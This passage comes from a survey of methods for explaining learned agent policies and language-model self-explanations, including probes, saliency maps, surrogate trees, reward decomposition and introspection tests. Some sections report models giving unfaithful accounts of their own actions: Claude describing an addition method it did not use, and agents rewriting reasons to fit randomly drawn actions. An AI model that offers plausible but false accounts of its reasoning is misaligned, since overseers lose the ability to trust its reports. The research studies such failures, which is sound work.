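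A probe can detect information that a network contains but does not use, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. They used 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the agent to reach the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then changed the network's memory, using the probes' patterns for "never" on the short route and for the first step of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with patterns from probes with random weights.

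| Success rate of edits | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These tests intervene on the plan itself and are good evidence that the plan influences the agent's moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It comes mainly from examples in which the network seemed to form a route, find it blocked and switch to another.

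Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested a network of the same design on harder puzzles in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the puzzle. A probe for the agent's own direction also made fairly good predictions, but editing that direction worked in only 7% of cases. An explanation based on this second probe could therefore predict the agent's path without identifying what produced it.

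In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues read the plan without probes. They found that particular channels, which are grids of numbers matching the board, correspond to directions. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers could not find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels.

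They also found that the network plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Researchers can use this to answer a contrastive question such as "why did you take this route instead of the longer one?"

The network usually picks the shorter of two routes because that route connects the box to the target first. Its path channels do not represent length, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training. The researchers used this fact about which route connects first to make the agent take the longer of two routes. In an example with two equally good routes, the network went down before going right because its weights slightly favoured "down", a reason that an explanation about the puzzle would have missed.

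### When a network finds a plan but does not follow it

Researchers have also found planning in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose neural network can play well without the engine's search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network represents future moves and that these representations affect its choice of move. In positions with a single best line of play, their probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, although this varies greatly between positions.

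But the network does not always play the winning move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move each layer would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. It identifies 8,648 chess puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. The network's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

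The later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to counteract this preference, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. In many of these cases, the network had already found the winning line, but its preference for safe play prevailed. It would be natural but false to explain its failure to sacrifice a piece by saying that it had missed the checkmate. Researchers who find a plan inside a network therefore still have to check whether the plan determined the move they want to explain.

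### How far the claim holds

Langley's claim that opaque policies "will not suffice" is a sensible default, but the Sokoban experiments show that it does not always hold. There is little basis for treating a stated goal as a particular policy's reason for acting until someone has found a plan inside that policy and tested the plan's effects.

Even the Sokoban network cannot explain itself, because it has no way to answer a question. Engineers could add a program that reads the path channels and outputs, "I am pushing this box right to get it to that target." If intervention tests confirmed that the plan determined the push, the answer would be faithful, much like an answer from Winikoff's goal-plan tree.

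This would be much harder for many other policies. The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million weights, and its memory is laid out like the board, so researchers knew roughly where to look for a plan. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Developers can make an agent easier to explain by building in an explicit planner. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested how well researchers could predict an agent's next five actions from its internal state. Predictions were significantly more accurate for agents with explicit plans than for agents whose plans are hidden among their other internal numbers, such as the Sokoban network.

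## Methods for explaining learned policies

Few learned policies include a planner whose plans people can read. To explain the others, researchers measure which parts of the input affect the action, train a simpler model to imitate the policy, or split the agent's expected reward into named parts. They can instead use a policy that people can read from the start.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) presents such maps for agents that play Atari games. The program blurs a small patch of one frame and runs the network on the blurred frame. The patch's saliency is half the sum of the squared changes in the action scores. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel and colours the patches with high saliency.

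The maze robot's two-pixel network illustrates the result. Its pixels had brightness 0.9 and 0.4, so blurring one might mean replacing it with their average, 0.65.

| | Score for left | Score for right | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.85 | 0 | |
| First pixel blurred | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Second pixel blurred | −0.03 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The map would mark the second pixel as more important. It would not show that blurring either pixel makes the robot turn right, because squaring the differences removes their direction.

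Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to work out the agents' strategies. Their Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot its opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But as the agent lined up the shot, the map highlighted little except its own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent and the ball always behaved the same way. This interpretation is reasonable, but playing the agent against an opponent that behaved differently would have tested it better than the map did.

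The researchers also tested the maps in an experiment where they knew the right answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame and trained agents to copy an expert agent. The hint encoded the expert's most likely action for some agents and was random for others. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but they could clearly do so from the maps in all three games tested. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind, 36% correctly judged that the agent with random hints had the more robust strategy, and 58% did so after seeing the maps.

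Researchers usually haven't planted a known cause for an agent's behavior, so they have to guess what a highlighted region in a saliency map means. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. Only three of these claims came with further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

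Blurring also produces images that the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game itself, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects and edit the score. If an explanation of the agent's behavior was right, the saliency map should have changed, or stayed the same, as the explanation implied.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often clear a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map highlighted this tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the brick pattern sideways. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right, so the map depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

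In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, possibly because the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's play got worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early, but the score remained about as salient as before.

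The test showed that the explanation was partly right, because the score did affect the agent's behaviour. This effect is surprising and hard to discover by watching the game. But the map could not show what the agent used the score for, or predict how much each change would hurt its play.

The tests did not support a third story, that the agent watched for nearby enemies. Across 1,000 frames, an enemy's saliency correlated at most weakly with its distance, and moving enemies closer barely changed their saliency. The agent might still have avoided nearby enemies, since this test measured saliency and not how often the agent escaped. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain it on their own. They tested agents trained with only one algorithm, so their results do not show how often such stories are wrong in general.

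Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also cautions that a saliency map may show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "flute" in the same picture. Such a map could not answer a contrastive question, such as why the network chose "husky" rather than "flute".

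In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) make saliency analysis more systematic. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and average the results over 50 frames. They use the same frames throughout training, so any change in the averages must come from the network, not the images. They then compare agents trained under different conditions and check for matching differences in behaviour, for example after changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout. They acknowledge that the averages alone cannot establish that a policy uses the highlighted objects.

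Tests of whether the maps are faithful have problems too. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the results can depend on how large a patch the researchers alter and what they replace it with. Two teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same map.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simpler model that researchers train to imitate a policy, in the hope that its workings will explain the policy's actions. It is often a decision tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe a widely cited method called VIPER, which works as follows:

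1. Run the network and record each situation it meets and the action it chooses.
2. Train a tree to choose the same actions.
3. Let the tree act, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the data, train a new tree and repeat, giving more weight to situations in which a wrong action would be costly.

The third step is necessary because the tree's mistakes lead it into situations that the network would never reach. The weighting in the fourth step keeps the tree small. For Pong, VIPER produced a tree that scored the maximum of 21 points with 769 nodes (its questions and final actions). Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to do as well.

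Researchers measure how well a surrogate imitates a policy by its fidelity:

fidelity = situations in which both choose the same action ÷ situations tested

Fidelity is an average, so a surrogate can score high and still fail at the task. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a network controlling a robot that starts in the middle of a corridor, with twenty squares on each side. A door in the second-to-last square on the left leads to the full reward, and the far right end gives slightly less. The network goes left and turns at the door. A surrogate that always goes left passes through 21 squares and agrees with the network in 20 of them, so its fidelity along that path is 95%, but it misses the door and gets no reward.

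This surrogate can't explain why the network turned at the door, because the surrogate would have walked past it. People tend to ask about unusual actions, and a surrogate may have been trained on few examples of those. Conversely, a surrogate that always moves right earns almost as much reward as the network while disagreeing with it almost everywhere, so high reward doesn't show that a surrogate imitates the network well.

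A user can check whether the surrogate agrees with the network about a given action, but it is harder to find out whether they agree for the same reason. In CoinRun's original levels, a decision tree that went wherever the coin was would have matched the agent that turned out to ignore the coin. The tree's explanation would have been false despite its excellent fidelity.

Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica approximated its predictions with a simple model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model could mimic the predictions by using race even if COMPAS did not. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

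A tree can also play perfectly in trials and still differ from the network it was extracted from. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 trial games. A verification program then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could oscillate and miss it. The original network handled that case correctly. Finding the fault served the researchers' purpose, which was to replace the network with a policy they could check and repair. But anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had the same fault.

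Recent surrogates vary widely in fidelity. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a tree with 199 nodes to imitate a network that manages a power grid. The tree agreed with the network's top choice in 78.3% of test situations, or 99.9% when a match anywhere in the top three counted. It gives engineers a good idea of the network's general behavior, such as which connections it checks first, but in more than a fifth of cases it would explain an action other than the network's top choice. A much larger surrogate, with 100 trees and 190,628 nodes in total, agreed only 63.3% of the time, so a more complex surrogate is not always more faithful.

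*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) monitored how closely a surrogate tree's actions matched those of a network trained to keep a system balanced. But its main test was whether the tree could keep the system balanced for 1,000 steps in each of 50 trials. This measures how well the tree would work as a replacement controller, not how well it explains the network. Some researchers also have a language model describe the surrogate in English, as in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). Even if the description matches the surrogate, it can be wrong about the original policy because the surrogate is wrong.

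### Reward decomposition

Designers often combine several considerations into a single reward. For example, a delivery robot might gain points for arriving on time and lose points for crossing roads, disturbing pedestrians and using its battery. Many agents learn to estimate the value of each action, Q(s, a), which is the total reward expected from taking action a in situation s and then continuing as usual. Some agents take the action with the highest value, but that total doesn't show which considerations produced it.

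Reward decomposition keeps them separate. The designers write the reward as a sum of several types, and the agent learns a value Qc for each type c. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the resulting equation:

Q(s, a) = Σc Qc(s, a)

Suppose the robot can go by road or through a park, and its values are as follows.

| Reward type | Road | Park | Park minus road |
|---|---|---|---|
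| Arriving on time | 9.0 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| Crossing roads | −4.0 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Disturbing pedestrians | −1.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Using the battery | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 4.0 | +1.5 |

The robot goes through the park because the park's total is higher. The last column shows why it chose the park over the road. The park is worse for punctuality and the battery, by a combined 2.5 points, but better for road crossings and pedestrians. The advantage in crossings alone outweighs both disadvantages. If crossings didn't count, the road would win by 6.5 to 4.5. The robot would still choose the park if pedestrians didn't count, so a short answer can leave them out.

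This explanation is faithful to the robot's values, because the robot adds up these numbers to make its choice. Researchers can also test the explanation by changing the numbers. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each part of the value by a weight that users can adjust after training. Setting the weight for crossings to zero would make this robot take the road, as the explanation implies. The test works best for a single choice, because the robot's other values are based on it continuing to avoid roads and may become inaccurate if the weight stays at zero.

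But the explanation doesn't show how the robot's neural network arrived at its values, such as the −4.0 for crossing roads. The network may have detected two busy junctions ahead, or it may have responded to a pavement colour that happened to go with busy junctions in training. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the value estimates for different reward types can share several layers of one network. The values are also predictions and can be wrong, so the robot might choose the park to avoid crossings that don't exist.

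The agent must also use the totals to select its action. Decomposing the estimates of the CoinRun agent's critic, for example, would have produced a table of values that had no direct role in the agent's choices.

Another limitation is that someone has to divide the reward into meaningful parts, preferably before training. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the code for an existing reward function and splits it into named components. This saves work, but an agent trained on the combined reward never compared those components. Values estimated for the components afterwards may correctly describe the consequences of the agent's actions without being the basis on which it chose them.

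The 2022 paper on policy summaries reports that, in a driving simulation, an agent trained with separate rewards learned about as well as one trained on the combined reward. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, make the method more detailed by estimating what an agent can expect at each future step after a given action. These estimates could show whether the robot expected to cross a road in the next minute or only at the end of its trip.

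### Policies that people can read

The most direct solution is to use a policy whose rules people can follow. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes such a policy in full, for a simulated car in a valley. The engine is too weak for the car to drive straight up the hill. The policy computes a score for each of three actions from the car's position p and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest score.

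| Action | Formula | Moving right (v = 0.03) | Moving left (v = −0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575 | −0.83 | 1.02 |
| Do nothing | −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63 | 0.15 | −1.21 |
| Push right | −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

The scores are for p = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley. There, the policy pushes the car in whichever direction it is already moving, so the car rocks back and forth and builds up speed. The arithmetic is no more complicated than the maze robot's, but the inputs are a position and a velocity instead of the brightness of two pixels. When the policy pushes the car right instead of left, it does so because the car is already moving right, and anyone can check this by changing v.

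Rudin argues that people should use models like this for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main argument is that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. A readable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes.

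She also rejects the common belief that readable models are less accurate. For data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past crimes, she says there is often no significant difference in accuracy. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending equally well. A complicated model also gives people more chances to enter data incorrectly. If 1% of entries are wrong, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain at least one error.

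Rudin's evidence comes mainly from prediction tasks, whereas an agent has to choose a long series of actions, often based on images. Kohler and colleagues measured how much performance agents lose with simpler policies by training roughly 40,000 small policies to imitate expert neural networks. The policies were formulas, decision trees with at most about 128 questions, and very small networks. On simple control problems, they almost always matched the experts. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, even though the Atari policies received a list of objects instead of raw pixels. None of the small policies solved the submarine game Seaquest, where each situation takes 180 numbers to describe.

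The performance lost by making policies readable depended on the task. Trees did well at Pong, where the larger, less readable policies failed. For a simulated moon landing, a small neural network offered the best balance between readability and performance. These results are only a rough guide to the loss, because the policies copied experts instead of learning the tasks themselves, and better training might produce stronger ones. Kohler and colleagues also measured readability by a policy's size and the time it took to choose an action; they did not test whether people understood the policies.

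A larger tree can perform better but may be too large for people to read. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues produced a tree that earned only about 4% less reward than the original network, but it had 9,757 nodes. Trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) contain about 1,800 different tests, although no single decision requires more than 15 of them. Such a tree can still be used to explain one action briefly and faithfully. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that with VIPER's deep trees, people can trace the rules that led to an action but cannot do the calculations themselves.

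Other researchers write policies as short programs. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that behaved similarly. The programs drove more smoothly than the networks in some cases and transferred more easily to new tracks. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its scheduling programs to a depth of four because people struggle to understand large ones, although deeper programs can perform better.

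*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) translates the network itself into a program. In a network like the maze robot's, each unit outputs either its total or zero, so two units give at most four cases, each with simple formulas for the scores. A program with these cases would choose exactly the same actions as the network. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so the program stays short only for small networks. The translation also can't give meaning to the inputs, so a program that compares two pixels explains little.

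*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) trades some accuracy for faithfulness. Its tree for a game strategy could draw on 156 summary measures at every branch, but the final version uses only five at a time. This makes the tree a less accurate copy of the original strategy, but lets its explanations show exactly the measures it uses, without leaving out dozens of small influences.

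Readable rules do not necessarily reveal a goal. The car's formulas, for example, do not refer to the top of the hill. The car might also depend on a neural network for its inputs, as the nuclear-inspection rover does, and the rules could not explain that network.

### Ranking the methods

The four methods differ in how closely their explanations are tied to what selects the action.

| Rank | Method | Connection to the action | What may still be wrong or missing |
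|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Readable policy | Its rules select the action | How another system produced its inputs |
| 2 | Reward decomposition | The total of its values selects the action | Where each value came from |
| 3 | Saliency map | It measures the network that selects the action | What the network does with the highlighted region |
| 4 | Surrogate model | It often chooses the same action | Both the action and the reason |

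Saliency maps are stronger evidence of how a policy works than surrogates are, because they come from experiments on the network itself. However, someone's interpretation of a map may be no better than a guess. Reward decomposition accurately explains a choice only if the agent makes that choice by comparing the decomposed values. If researchers estimate the values afterwards, the table of values is another surrogate.

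The ranking does not measure how useful each method is. Readable policies and reward decomposition usually have to be part of the design, so engineers who already have a trained network may only be able to use saliency maps and surrogates. These can still help them decide what to test. If a map highlights the score in Amidar, or a coin determines the agent's direction in a surrogate tree, the engineers can change the score or move the coin and see what the network does.

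## Explanations that language agents write after acting

Engineers can also train a separate network to explain a learned policy in plain English. One way is to collect the reasons people give for their own actions and train the network to write similar reasons for an agent's actions. People find these explanations convincing. Agents built on language models may explain themselves in much the same way, since they also learned to give reasons from text written by people.

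### Reasons borrowed from human players

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) tried this with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. Twelve people thought aloud as they played, giving spoken reasons for 225 moves. The researchers used these reasons to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates suitable sentences for any situation and move. They then trained a neural network to turn a situation and a move into such a sentence, much as translation software turns French into English.

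The network's sentences matched the right grammar rule for 69% to 80% of test moves, depending on the map. Always using a map's most common rule would have matched 17% to 20%. But the grammar depends only on the move and the layout of the game before and after it, so the score measures how well the network reproduces what a person might say, not whether it gives the agent's reason.

The researchers then asked 53 people to imagine that their survival depended on robots fetching food through dangerous terrain. Participants watched three robots that moved identically. One gave the network's reasons, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers. Participants ranked the robots by how satisfied they were with what each one expressed, and the robot that gave reasons was most often ranked first.

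*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), a larger study, trained the network directly on people's words. Sixty players explained over 2,000 moves aloud while playing a version of Frogger that paused after each move. Another 128 people rated explanations of five moves on whether each explanation gave them confidence in the character, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's explanations scored better on all four criteria than human explanations picked at random from the collection, but worse than the best human ones.

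The researchers trained one version of the network on only the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog and another on the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first generated an explanation that there were cars to the left and in front, and the second that a more central position would leave more time to react. When 65 people compared the two styles, 48 had more confidence in an agent that gave whole-board explanations and 15 in one that gave the narrower kind. Most also preferred the whole-board style for explaining failures and unexpected actions.

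Ehsan and colleagues do not claim that these explanations are faithful. They argue that people often lack full access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, yet listeners still gain some insight from them. The explanations are easy for non-experts to understand, and a network can write them quickly enough for people working alongside a robot. The researchers accept that other methods may need to supplement them when someone needs a more accurate account.

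The main objection is that the network receives no information about how the agent chose its move, so two agents with different policies would get the same explanation for the same move in the same situation. In the 2019 ratings, the moves came from human players rather than an artificial agent, but participants still rated how well each explanation helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did".

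The whole-board version can also include things the agent never saw. Ehsan and colleagues found that an agent could learn to play Frogger well with only a limited view around the frog. If the whole-board network were used to explain that agent's moves, the explanation might include a log outside the agent's view. Most participants would probably prefer that explanation, given how they compared the two styles.

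Some participants wanted explanations for practical purposes. One hoped to find and fix the faulty step behind a robot's mistake, and another thought that knowing an agent's plans would make it possible to catch mistakes early. An explanation written without access to the policy is unreliable for both purposes. Plausible explanations are easier to defend for a game character, because the player may only want to be entertained.

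### Why a language model may do something similar

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel for a conference. The search tool returns five hotels, and the assistant books the first one. When the user asks why, the assistant writes that the hotel is a short walk from the venue and includes breakfast. Both statements are true, but the assistant might have booked whichever hotel was listed first.

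A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. When the user asks for a reason, that text includes the request, the search results and the booking, but not the calculation that led to the booking. People often write that they chose a hotel for its location or breakfast, and hardly ever because it was first in a list. The model can therefore produce a plausible answer from the transcript and the reasons people usually give.

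The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) takes this argument further, arguing that genuine introspection is unlikely because models generate self-explanations through the same process as their predictions, without access to information about that process.

The argument shows that a model can answer without using information about what caused its action, but not that it always does. When a model processes a transcript, it calculates internal numbers for each piece of text, and its later calculations can use them. Some information about what produced the booking may therefore still be available when the model writes its explanation. Researchers need experiments to find out whether the model uses it. Much of this information may be lost if a different model answers the question or if the software has replaced the transcript with a summary.

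*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, Claude's developer, compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 with the model's own explanation. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, while another calculated that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, writing that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

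The school method also gives 95, so nobody could have discovered the mismatch by checking the arithmetic. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of adding during training. This is only one kind of calculation in one model, and the tracing method gives an approximate and incomplete picture of the network. A model that misdescribes how it adds might still report correctly why it booked a hotel. Even so, the example shows that a model can write a fluent, step-by-step account of a method it did not use.

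### Reasons rewritten to fit the action

In one experiment, language agents produced post hoc rationalisations. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, simulated groups of security analysts, all played by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. Each agent decided whether to escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it, and gave a one-sentence reason. The researchers tested whether a few agents that always chose dismissal could sway the others, which they called honest agents. In some runs, agents could read the reasons their partners had given in earlier rounds.

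The software slightly raised the probability of whichever of the two options the model had rated more likely, then drew the action at random using the adjusted probabilities. The action could therefore differ from the decision that the model wrote. For example, if the model gave dismissal a probability of 60% and wrote a reason for dismissing the alert, the adjustment would raise that probability to 64%, but the software would still escalate the alert in 36% of such cases.

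| Share of honest agents' decisions | Reasons visible to partners | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Action contradicted the written reason | 27.2% | 3.3% |
| Model wrote a new reason | 11.0% | 0% |
| Reason left blank | 16.2% | 3.3% |

Whenever the action contradicted the model's reason, the software discarded the reason. In the runs with visible reasons, it could then have the model write a new one to fit the action. This happened in about 10,000 of 92,874 decisions. Each time, the model had argued for one action, a random draw had selected the other, and the model then argued for that one. Magistrali and Shani call the new explanations post hoc justifications. A partner who read one could not tell it apart from a reason the model had written before the draw.

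The 27.2% figure results from this experimental design and does not estimate how often language models rationalise. But ordinary use usually involves some randomness too, because the software draws each piece of text from several weighted options. If the travel assistant is almost equally likely to book either of two hotels, a random draw can decide which one it books, and the assistant will then praise that hotel in its explanation.

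*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input again. It argues that researchers should therefore not treat a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. If they repeated the hotel request 100 times and the assistant booked the same hotel in only 55 runs, a complete explanation would have to include the fact that the choice was close.

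### Accounts of poker moves

A simpler check is to compare an agent's account with the situation and with what the agent did. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for six language models that played Texas hold'em poker against one another and against simple programs. Each player gets two private cards. After a first round of betting, the dealer reveals three shared cards, then a fourth, and then a fifth, with more betting after each step.

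Before each move, the model wrote a one- or two-sentence explanation and stated the strength of its hand, its intended level of risk and its goal. A language model judge then read the explanation alongside the cards, the bets and the move, and assessed whether the explanation was probably a rationalisation. A program with fixed rules made a separate check.

| Stage of the game | Decisions | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by the fixed rules |
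|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that accounts become less faithful as decisions become more complex. The models wrote these accounts before they moved, so the accounts were not literally post hoc, but the reasons they gave could still be false. However, neither check had access to what produced the move. Both could only test for consistency, and an account can be consistent without being faithful, or the reverse.

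Suppose a model raises the bet because it mistakes a weak hand for a strong one. If it writes that it has a strong hand, the account is faithful, because that belief led to the raise. But the judge's instructions require a low consistency score whenever the stated strength does not match the actual hand. Models may well misread their hands more often once there are shared cards, which could explain part of the increase in the table.

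Suppose that another model raises whenever the previous player has raised, whatever its cards. If it has a strong hand and gives this as its reason, the account will match the cards and the move, and the judge will probably accept it. To discover the mistake, someone would have to give the model weaker cards and see whether it still raises.

The checks measured more than consistency. The judge had to give a low score for hand strength if the account did not mention it, although a short account can be accurate in what it says. The fixed rules flagged the accounts of all 278 moves that the researchers classed as high-risk, compared with 11% of the accounts of other moves. This suggests that the flags depended partly on the move itself.

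Wang and colleagues got stronger evidence about one influence on the models' moves by changing the models' profiles of their opponents. Each model kept these profiles as numbers, including ratings of aggressiveness and risk tolerance, and received them before each decision. When the researchers changed one number and reran the decision, the move changed in about a quarter of cases, and nearly 90% of those changes went in the expected direction. If a model writes that it called a bet because the opponent is aggressive, rerunning that decision with a less aggressive profile would test the claim much better than the judge can.

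### Can models report what influenced them?

Other experiments suggest that a model's account of itself can contain information that is not in the transcript. A good test needs a cause that researchers know but the model could not guess from human text.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) created such causes by training models to make choices, for example between apartments, according to randomly generated preferences. One model might have to give a lot of weight to quiet surroundings and very little to natural light. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave to each feature. Because the weights were random, knowing what apartment hunters typically prefer would not help a model answer correctly.

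The models reported their weights accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate. The improvement carried over, at least partly, to decisions the models had not learned to make through this training. This is good evidence that a model can report something about how it makes a choice. But a few weights on named features are unusually easy to report. An agent's decision to delete a file might depend on an instruction, a web page and several earlier mistakes, and nobody would have a list of weights to check its explanation against.

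In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and a second model to predict the first model's answers from examples of its behaviour. The first model generally did better on simple tasks, such as predicting one character of an answer, but not on more complex ones. Its advantage on the simple tasks suggests that it used information about itself that the examples did not provide.

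In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested self-reports by changing a model's internal state. He recorded the pattern of internal numbers associated with a concept, added it to the model's calculations, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective setting.

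Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent why it acted. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal numbers from before the word appeared, the model more often answered that the word was intentional.

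The transcript was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the model's internal numbers. This is evidence that a model's explanation can depend on more than the visible text. But the model had not chosen the word, so the reason it gave for choosing it was made up, even though the explanation drew on the model's earlier state.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the prediction test that Langley and colleagues proposed, with language models instead of people making the predictions. They tested the explanations of 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using tasks from seven datasets. In one dataset, the model read a short description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer.

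The researchers then chose another patient from the same dataset who differed in one or two features. They told a second model, the predictor, how the first model had answered about the original patient, and asked it to predict the first model's answer about the new one. The predictor did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. For example, if the first model had written that the original patient's age was decisive, the predictor would have a reason to expect a different answer about a new patient who differed only in age.

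Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they gain 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a normalised gain of 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

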